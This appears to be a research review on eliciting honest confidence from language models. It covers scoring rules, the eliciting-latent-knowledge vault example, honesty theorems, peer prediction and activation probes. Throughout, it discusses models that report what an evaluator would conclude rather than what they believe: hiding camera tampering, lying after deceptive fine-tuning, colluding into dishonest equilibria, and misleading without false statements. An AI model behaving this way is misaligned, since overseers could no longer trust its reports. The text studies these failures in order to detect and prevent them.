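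That doesn't mean the stated confidence moved towards the internal signal. For both models, token probability had the best AUROC of the output measures. The researchers didn't ask the original model to state a confidence in this test, so there is no earlier report to compare with the trained model's. The trained model's 0.125 is the error of its stated confidence after recalibration on known outcomes. DCPO's confidence reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, so even a clear result would be about a different kind of training.

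### Do report and probe move together?

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's reports and activations respond to the same changes. They removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In another 489 cases, they added a misleading article that Claude Sonnet had written. Each time, they recorded the change in the stated probability, averaged over several responses, and the change in a probe's estimate.

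Across all these cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the changes went in the same direction 84% of the time. The model's written reasoning reflected these changes less reliably. In 23% of the cases where removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 0.05, the reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation. In those cases, the probe still moved in the same direction as the report 78.5% of the time. Some of these shifts may have been due to chance, because each prompt had only three responses.

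This is better evidence of a link than two similar calibration figures, because it follows the same question as the evidence changes. In this model, the stated probability isn't a fixed label for a type of question. But an article changes many things at once. The forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. If the report and the probe both respond to whether some article seems to settle the question, they will move together when that article is removed. That would be a sensible basis for confidence, but the report and the probe could still differ when an article looks decisive and the model doubts it for some other reason.

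Another result suggests that the reports depend more on the question than on the answer. When a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, had to answer without any reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on only 67% of the test questions. Its stated confidence stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. For the smaller forecaster, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had written anything. Both the report and the probe may therefore largely reflect how answerable the question looks.

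### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Sarfati and colleagues suggest training models to state their internal confidence and checking whether this sharpens or degrades the signal that probes read. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model with a scoring reward and another with a reward for correctness alone, then probe the original and both trained copies. The copy trained for correctness alone is needed because any reinforcement learning may change the activations.

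The researchers should give all three versions the same questions with the same written answers, since otherwise a change in the answers could look like a change in confidence. They should also test each trained copy with both the probe they fitted before training and a newly fitted one. If the old probe fails and the new one works, training has moved the signal or changed its form. If both fail, the signal is probably gone.

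Two good predictors of correctness will agree even if neither depends on the other, so agreement between the report and the probe doesn't show that the report uses the internal signal. Suppose both average 0.8 on right answers and 0.4 on wrong ones. They will be correlated overall, but if they have nothing else in common, the correlation will vanish among the right answers alone. If the report uses the same signal as the probe, it should also be low on the right answers where the probe is low.

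The decisive step would be to change what the model believes without changing the cues. In the earlier example, the model writes 0.9 for famous films and 0.5 for obscure ones. The researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to train it further on invented documents that repeatedly name the wrong director for a few obscure films. They would check that the model now bets and acts on the false claims, and then ask for its confidence.

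If the report follows the belief, it should rise towards 0.9 for those films. If it follows fame, it should stay at 0.5, which would be closer to the truth but further from what the model believes. The researchers should give the same documents to the copy trained only for correctness, to see whether the scoring reward strengthened the link between belief and report or only preserved it. They could also edit the internal signal and measure whether the same edit moves the report further after scoring-rule training than before.

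## What does the score elicit when nobody can check the answer?

In the experiments so far, the researchers could look up the right answer, work it out or wait for it. When nobody can check the answer, trainers have to score reports against something else, usually the judgement of a person or another model. A proper scoring rule works just as well with a judgement, but it then rewards the model for predicting that judgement rather than the right answer.

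### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI operates the vault's many devices to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI's central component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage this model rates highly.

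Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. People approve both because the footage looks equally good. But the predictor must have inferred that something would happen to the camera in order to predict the tampered footage. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such information when asked.

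An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The developers train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation. But training could produce either of two reporters:

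- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the difference by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables. The person has one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to its location. The simulator takes only the footage from the predictor's variables and runs the person's reasoning on it.

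The two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward whenever people judge correctly. When the footage would mislead people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

### A proper score for the wrong event

Now suppose the reporter states a probability and the trainers score it with the Brier rule, using an evaluator's label as the outcome. In one case of hidden tampering, the model gives a 5% probability to the diamond being safe, but a 90% probability to the evaluator labelling it safe. If the model reports 0.05, its expected loss is

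0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.8125.

If it reports 0.9, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Scores based on what really happened to the diamond would reverse the order:

| Report | Expected loss against the label | Expected loss against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Because the rule is still proper, even a reporter with perfectly accurate credences would report 0.9. The score depends on whether the evaluator will say "safe", and 0.9 is her honest probability of that. In the earlier case of a model that was 90% confident but only 60% accurate, the reward at least favoured the more accurate number. Here the model's belief about the diamond is already accurate, and the reward favours reporting a wrong number instead.

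Trainers could try to avoid this by scoring only cases that people can judge reliably. If the labels are always right, the probability that the label is "safe" equals the probability that the diamond is safe, so both reporters give the same number and both are optimal. But even a few predictable labelling errors give the simulator a lower average loss than the translator. If 2% of the training cases were like the one in the table, the difference would be about 0.014.

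Labels that are right where an ordinary observer would be wrong favor the translator instead. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. If that person stages a theft, a translator that reports 0.05 loses 0.0025, and a simulator that reports 0.9 loses 0.81.

A third reporter could also do well on these cases by simulating a very careful person who checks for every trick that a human operator might have thought of. It would get the staged thefts right but miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Trainers could use AI assistants to improve people's understanding and so stage harder cases, but a reporter could then simulate a person with that improved understanding. Even if the assistants are honest and work well, the predictor may learn things through gradient descent that would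 take far more computation to discover and explain in human terms. The predictor could then have information about some kinds of tampering that nobody can label.

### Turning the problem into theorems

Friedl and colleagues describe ELK with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables in which arrows stand for causes. Some variables describe the world, and others are the agent's decisions or its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable before deciding.

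One of their examples is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the temperature and other measurements, and arrows run from these measurements to the AI's answer. The developers have no measurement of sunshine itself, so they can't make the reward depend on it directly, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is "latent" for them, though they may be able to infer it.

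Two diagrams use the same variables, one showing the world as it is and the other as the agent believes it to be. As before, a truthful answer matches the world and an honest answer matches the agent's belief. Here, that belief is the value the agent considers most probable, based on its own diagram and what it sees. The agent must give a single value, such as "sunny", rather than a probability.

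Friedl and colleagues begin with a case in which honest and truthful answers coincide. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally however the probabilities in its environment shift. For instance, such an agent stops relying on a wind gauge that jams at zero. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent close enough to this ideal must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If the agent's observations also leave only one answer with any probability, which is a strict condition, its best guess will be the true answer, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

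The next theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most likely label differs from the most likely truth, as with the stolen diamond. Answers are rewarded for matching the label, so every robustly capable agent gives the most likely label and is dishonest. The proof uses the previous result to show that the agent doesn't believe its answer, but that result covers only questions the agent can answer with certainty from its observations. This gap looks fixable, because an accurate model should also identify the most probable answer when some uncertainty remains.

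The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who are always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. Suppose an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The AI could learn to report whether the code works or what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward in training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

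### What the impossibility theorem assumes

A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could produce either. Under this assumption, perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem leaves open whether the chance of a dishonest one is 1% or 99%.

Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract: no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But gradient descent may find one agent much more easily than another that receives identical feedback. If developers knew that it always found the honest one, they would not be indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

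The framework also assumes that the agent and its environment have the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. If an AI understood the vault without any concept that corresponds to the diamond, this definition of honesty wouldn't cover its answers about the diamond. The first two theorems assume that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so they don't cover forecasts that change the event they predict.

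### From best guesses to probabilities

Friedl and colleagues leave probability reports aside because language models mostly make plain assertions. Their appendix notes Heinrich's (2014) result that no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value of a variable. This applies to continuous quantities, such as an exact temperature. If the possible answers form a fixed list, a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other is enough, because each answer's expected reward is its probability.

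One step in the proof of the theorem about truthful and honest answers shows that a capable enough agent's probability for each answer is close to the true probability given what the agent sees, even when its observations don't settle the question. The agent's credence would therefore be a good forecast. This supports the earlier argument that honesty can be a by-product of accuracy, provided that trainers score reports against true outcomes. However, few real systems could come close to acting optimally under every possible shift.

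Evaluator errors distort reported probabilities more easily than best guesses. An error affects the best guess only if it changes which answer is most likely. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the probability of the evaluator's label, even when that differs from the probability of the truth. Suppose evaluators mislabel 10% of cases at random. An agent that is 95% sure the diamond is safe expects the label "safe" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Its best guess is still "safe", but the best probability to report is 0.86 instead of 0.95.

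The impossibility theorem extends to probabilities with little change. When every training label is right, the translator and the simulator output the same probabilities, so any scoring rule, proper or not, gives them the same score.

### Will training favour the translator anyway?

If the rewards are equal, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues look for features of the translator that training could favour, then for cases where favouring each feature would fail.

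The translator might be simpler than the simulator, because it only needs to map the predictor's representations to human concepts, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, say from solid objects to molecules to fields, the translation becomes more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size. The argument for the translator's simplicity is weaker still for a language model, which may already have most of a human simulator because pretraining taught it to predict what people write.

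The translator might also be faster, because it can reuse the predictor's work instead of reasoning through the case again from a person's point of view. A penalty for computation could then favour it, and its advantage might grow with the size of the predictor. The penalty fails if simulating human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more promising than those they had considered earlier, because they can't rule out that someone could design training data for which the translator clearly needs less computation.

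Another approach is to compare answers across cases, such as two nearly identical situations where the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A simulator would report tampering only in the first, and people might notice the inconsistency. A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to look consistent, though this might take more computation than answering honestly.

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works no matter what model gradient descent produces, and Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at about 50%. Developers who accept weaker assurance could also use information besides the model's answers, such as its activations, or change what the model learns about how its answers will be evaluated.

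### Do models generalise from easy questions to hard ones?

Some optimists expect that training a model on questions people can check will also make it answer honestly on questions they can't. Research on "easy-to-hard generalisation" offers indirect and mixed evidence on this.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models. They divided each dataset into ten levels, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew. Sometimes a model did worse at a distant level than it had before this training. An earlier study by Hase and others (2024) found, more encouragingly,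 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard test questions as training on hard data.

The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models with several methods on problems that correspond to small graphs, with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and GRPO did best. However, transfer was harder when the underlying task stayed the same but its representation changed.

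None of these experiments can distinguish a translator, which tells the truth, from a simulator, which predicts what a competent grader would say. They measure whether models get harder problems right, and the answer key is meant to be correct at every level of difficulty, so both models would give the same answers.

Difficulty for a model also differs from difficulty for a person. Kordi and colleagues found that their rankings had little to do with most human measures, such as a question's school grade. The diamond question is hard for people to check, but it may be easy for a system that has already predicted the theft. Poor transfer to problems that models find hard therefore isn't strong evidence that honesty would fail to transfer in the vault.

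A more direct test would use an evaluator with known blind spots. Researchers could train a model with a Brier reward on cases that this evaluator labels correctly, then ask it for probabilities on cases where they know the truth and can predict the evaluator's mistake. A translator's reports would follow the truth, while a simulator's would follow the mistake. A good result would be encouraging, but it would still come from cases where researchers could find out the truth.

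### Correcting for a fallible evaluator

Trainers can correct for labelling errors if the errors are random and they know how common they are. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, develop scoring rules that do this. Let e₁ be the chance that the label is wrong when the claim is true, and e₀ the chance that it is wrong when the claim is false. The aim is a loss that, averaged over the labelling errors, equals the loss the report would have had against the truth. For the Brier score, this requires

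- a loss of [(1 − e₀)(1 − q)² − e₁q²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label says "true"
- a loss of [(1 − e₁)q² − e₀(1 − q)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label says "false".

The correction is impossible only when e₀ + e₁ = 1, because the label then carries no information about the truth. When the two rates add up to less than 1, a reporter who expects the label "true" with probability r does best to report

(r − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

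or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range.

Suppose evaluators call 30% of stolen diamonds safe and 10% of safe diamonds stolen. A reporter who thinks there is a 5% chance that the diamond is safe expects the label "safe" with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. The ordinary Brier score would elicit 0.33. The corrected score elicits (0.33 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.05, which is her credence.

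The correction works only if the model can't predict the evaluator's errors better than the two error rates do. In the vault example, the model can recognise that this particular tampering will probably fool the evaluator, so it expects the label "safe" with probability 0.9. Its best report under the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1, even though it believes the diamond is almost certainly gone. To prevent this, the trainers would need the error rate for this kind of tampering, but they can't recognise the cases where it applies.

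### Scoring models against one another

Without labels, trainers can still compare reports from several models. Liu and Chen propose a method in which three people work on each task. It uses their reports, plus one piece of information about how common true claims are, to estimate how often people err. It then uses another person's report as the noisy label in a corrected score. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to the participants' true Brier scores.

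The method assumes that, given the true answer, one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If each person is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, two people agree on a yes/no question 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Copies of one language model share their training and probably many of their mistakes. If they were right 80% of the time but always made the same mistakes, they would agree every time, and the method could then estimate their accuracy at 100%. Different prompts might make the copies disagree more often, but misconceptions from their shared training would probably remain.

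Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, called peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate "expert" model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert saw earns

log(the probability the expert gave afterwards) − log(the probability it gave before),

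where both probabilities are for the answer that the expert was trying to predict. The expert earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions. This is possible without knowing the truth, because the expert forecasts an answer that the trainers can see.

If all the models start from the same probabilities, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to change its strategy. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty can still be an approximate equilibrium without this shared starting point if the group is large and diverse.

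In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the opinions of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In separate tests with models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size.

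These are good results for such a weak expert, but three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so honest answers also predicted the other answers well. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover deception by one model at a time, not collusion.

Models could reach the same result as collusion without coordinating if training had turned most of them into human simulators. Suppose the expert first gives "safe" a probability of 0.8, then raises it to 0.95 if another model reports "safe" or lowers it to 0.2 if that model reports "stolen". The footage shows a diamond, so all the simulators report "safe". A simulator then scores log(0.95/0.8), or about 0.17, while a lone translator that reports "stolen" scores log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Liu and Chen note that in experiments with people, groups settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

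Qiu and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward than the honest one. But their proof assumes each model has only one piece of private information, its own answer. A model in the vault may represent both where the diamond is and what people would conclude from the footage. If the copies can predict each other's answers better when they all report what people would conclude, peer prediction will reward them for doing so.

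## Can a probe read the belief directly?

A scoring reward can grade only what a model writes, whereas a probe reads the model's activations. The meaning of the probe's output depends on how researchers fit the probe, so that output is not necessarily the belief that the written number should match.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to predict from a model's activations whether its answers are right.

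1. They have the model answer several thousand questions and record its activations at one token in one layer, for instance at the end of each answer. This gives a few thousand numbers per question.
2. They label each question 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which adds a constant to a linear probe's weighted sum to get a total z. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. A program adjusts the weights to minimise the log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign flipped.
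4. They test the probe on questions that they left out of the fitting. With thousands of weights, a probe can match its training labels by chance, so its accuracy on the training questions means little.

Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, it rewards the probe for accurate probabilities. If 70 out of 100 questions with similar activations have right answers, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest loss for those questions. With enough data, the probe estimates the probability that an answer is right given the activations, as closely as a weighted sum allows.

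That probability can differ from the model's credence. The earlier model had a credence of 0.9 in answers that were right 60% of the time. Even if a probe could copy that 0.9 directly from the model's activations, fitting would drive the probe's output to 0.6, because the labels record whether the answers were right. To get 0.9, researchers would need labels for what the model believes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for producing such labels.

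If a probe works on new questions, the activations must contain information about correctness, but the network may never use that information, as with Miao and Ungar's accuracy signal. The information may also come from just the question's topic and wording. Researchers can check this by fitting a second classifier to the text alone.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature that gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. They expected few features other than truth to meet this condition.

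They turned each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they did the same for "No", since a probe could otherwise just detect the last word. A linear probe then gives probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the two versions are true, and fitting minimises

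[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The CCS loss doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so it isn't a scoring rule. A probe that faithfully decoded a credence of 0.7 would have a higher loss than one that rounded it up to 1. So even a successful CCS probe is better suited to finding which answer a model favours than to measuring how sure it is.

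The loss also stays the same if p₊ and p₋ are swapped, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues mostly chose the assignment that was more accurate on the test questions, although they describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these datasets, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for taking the answer the model found more probable after correcting for a bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. CCS probes also transferred well between tasks. Those fitted to product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets.

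The most interesting test for eliciting beliefs put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have kept track of the truth while imitating errors, but it may also have performed badly because the prompt was unusual. The second explanation is plausible because Burns and colleagues found that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, and most of the other models were hardly affected by the wrong answers.

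### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe on LLaMA 30B (the model is named in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work). They found that both probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, such as the loss of accuracy on negated sentences described earlier. They also argue that consistency can't be enough to identify truth, even if language models have beliefs.

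Farquhar and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let p₊ be 1 and p₋ be 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two always add up to 1, and neither is ever between 0 and 1, so the loss is zero. The CCS loss therefore doesn't favor a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks whether the number of letters is even. The theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe can detect every such property, or that fitting will find it. In practice, what the probe finds depends on which features stand out most in the activations.

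To see what stands out in a model's activations, the researchers added distractions to film reviews and asked three models whether each review was positive. The main results come from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, every prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler methods that find the main pattern in the activations dropped to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the last word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about them.

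Unlike the word "Banana", opinions are common in real datasets. When the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times.

In a third experiment, Alice sorted example texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. The experiment never stated her opinion about the new texts. When those texts were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

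These results raise the human simulator problem again, because the beliefs of the people a model represents can be as coherent as its own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes how CCS normalises activations, because the most prominent feature in them may not be knowledge. Such changes may stop probes from picking up distracting words such as "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more consistency requirements could still pick up someone else's beliefs. They also acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs at all, because a probe that only checked whether her "positive" matched the answer's "positive" would give the same result.

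### Models that give Bob's answer

The worry in the vault example was that a model would represent the truth but report what a person would conclude. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built small models that behave a little like this. They fine-tuned eight open models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one of the 12 datasets, the mistake is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high.

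The researchers fitted probes only to prompts with Alice, where the model's output matches the right answer, so the probes could have learned to detect either one. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob, where the two differ.

Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When fitted only to Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. Matching Bob's answers would have given 0.53, and the best available reading of Alice's would have given 0.87. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead, so a probe on the wrong layer could end up predicting what the model was about to write.

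CCS recovered 54% in the harder test. Because it needs no labels, the researchers could also fit it to all the data, including Bob's prompts. This should be its great advantage, but it then recovered only 15%.

This is the best early evidence that a probe can find the right answer when the output is wrong. But fine-tuning had rewarded these models for giving either the right or the wrong answer, depending on a name. In the addition task, the name came after the sum, so the network processed the sum before the name that determined which answer to give. Training that always rewarded the evaluator's answer would do less to encourage a model to keep the correct one in such an accessible form. These models also had at most 12 billion parameters, and their training did not reward hiding the truth from a probe.

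### What newer probes predict

More recent studies examine agents and multi-step reasoning, though still mostly in small models. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied three coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had up to ten turns per task to run commands and see the results. For each attempt, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations from the end of every action and reduced the average to 64 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict success from those numbers, choosing its settings by Brier score.

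These are the AUROCs for the largest model. The trajectory method uses 48 statistics about how token probabilities change over the attempt.

| Tasks | Average token probability | Trajectory of token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| SQL queries | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Python functions | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |

Across the three models and three kinds of task, the probe beat the trajectory method in eight of nine comparisons. On the smallest model's Python tasks, token probability had an ECE of 0.002 after recalibration, but its AUROC was only 0.52.

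The study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the agent's transcript. By the later turns, the model has seen error messages and query results, and a person reading them could often guess how the attempt would end. Mammen and colleagues tested each probe only on the kind of task they had fitted it on, so we don't know whether a probe fitted on SQL tasks would work on Python tasks.

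Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested transfer more directly. They gave models a chain of arithmetic steps and silently replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants (3 to 8 billion parameters), while the best measure based on token probabilities reached between 0.57 and 0.69. When the researchers fitted the probe without one type of error, such as answers ten times too large, it still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91, so it can't have been relying only on the appearance of particular errors.

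Yet the models never expressed doubt unprompted in their ordinary mode. When asked for a rating, they mostly chose one of two extremes, and their answers were wrong about as often at one extreme as at the other. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying.

The same probe performed at about chance level when predicting whether a corrupted step would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The researchers had fitted it to detect corruption, and a probe fitted to failures might have done better. The models also answered only 23% to 31% of the clean problems correctly, which left few cases where the corruption could have spoiled a right answer. Still, a probe can detect corrupted steps almost perfectly without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong, so a developer can't treat an error probe's output as the model's confidence in its answer.

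### Before the answer

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, probed five Qwen2.5 models before they had written anything. The probes were trained to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual, which is a measure of the model's consistency, not its accuracy. On average, the probes became informative at about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for maths.

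The researchers also fitted a classifier to the words in each question, giving more weight to rare words. In 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, the early probe did no better than this classifier, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model can tell almost immediately whether it remembers a fact. The best later layer beat the classifier in all 11, but partly because the researchers kept only combinations in which some layer did.

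The study also compared three measures of confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Measure, after calibration on known answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.147 |

All three methods had lower Brier scores than the 0.202 that reporting 0.28 every time would have given, so each contained some information. The probe was clearly more informative than the stated confidence, even though their calibration errors were nearly the same. Agreement between samples did slightly better than the probe but took about ten times as much compute.

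### Truth, lies and answers in words

Some researchers use truth probes as lie detectors, but a probe that sorts every statement into true or false has no category for statements on which the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. A model can also mislead people without stating anything false, and then even a perfect truth probe would have no false statement to flag. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some of the three open models he tested reliably misled in this way.

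A probe also has to beat the much simpler method of asking the model. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model to lie. The best method, asking a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. The researchers also tried truth probes, which evidently did no better than that.

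Another recent approach replaces the logistic regression with a language model. An activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question about them, such as "Does the model think this answer is correct?", and answers in words. Its developers train it on cases where they know the correct answer, then use it for new questions that nobody has built a probe for.

This makes oracles flexible, but their training labels leave the same gap between truth and belief. An oracle could also answer from its own knowledge. Suppose the activations reveal that the question is about the capital of Australia. The oracle could answer "Canberra" from memory, even if the other model believed the answer was Sydney. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the oracle on claims about which the two models disagree.

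### What would strengthen the case for belief?

As with the accuracy signal, the most direct test is to push the model's activations along the probe's direction and see whether both its stated number and its decisions change. Researchers should also push equally hard in random directions, since any large disturbance might make a model less confident.

The probe that predicts best may not be the right one for this test. Logistic regression gives weight to any information that helps it predict, even if the network doesn't use that information. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between average activations on true and false examples had far more effect on the models' output. This simpler direction also recovered 72% of the gap on contrast pairs in the harder test, almost as much as logistic regression.

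A belief should also stay the same when the prompt's wording changes. For Mistral 7B, one of Mallen and colleagues' models, supervised logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 87% of the gap with one fixed prompt format, and CCS recovered 67%. When the researchers mixed ten or more formats, logistic regression still recovered 83%, but CCS fell to −1%.

Stated confidence is also inconsistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90%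 or more. A probe whose output stayed the same across such formats and predicted when the model would pass would be a more plausible measure of belief than the stated number.

The hardest requirement is that the probe work on questions without labels, where developers would most like to use it. Researchers can imitate this situation by hiding labels they have, as Mallen and colleagues did with the hard questions. They can also create labels for any question, without an answer key, from the model's own samples, as Ghosh and colleagues did. But a human simulator would give the same misleading answer every time, so a probe for consistency would indicate high confidence.

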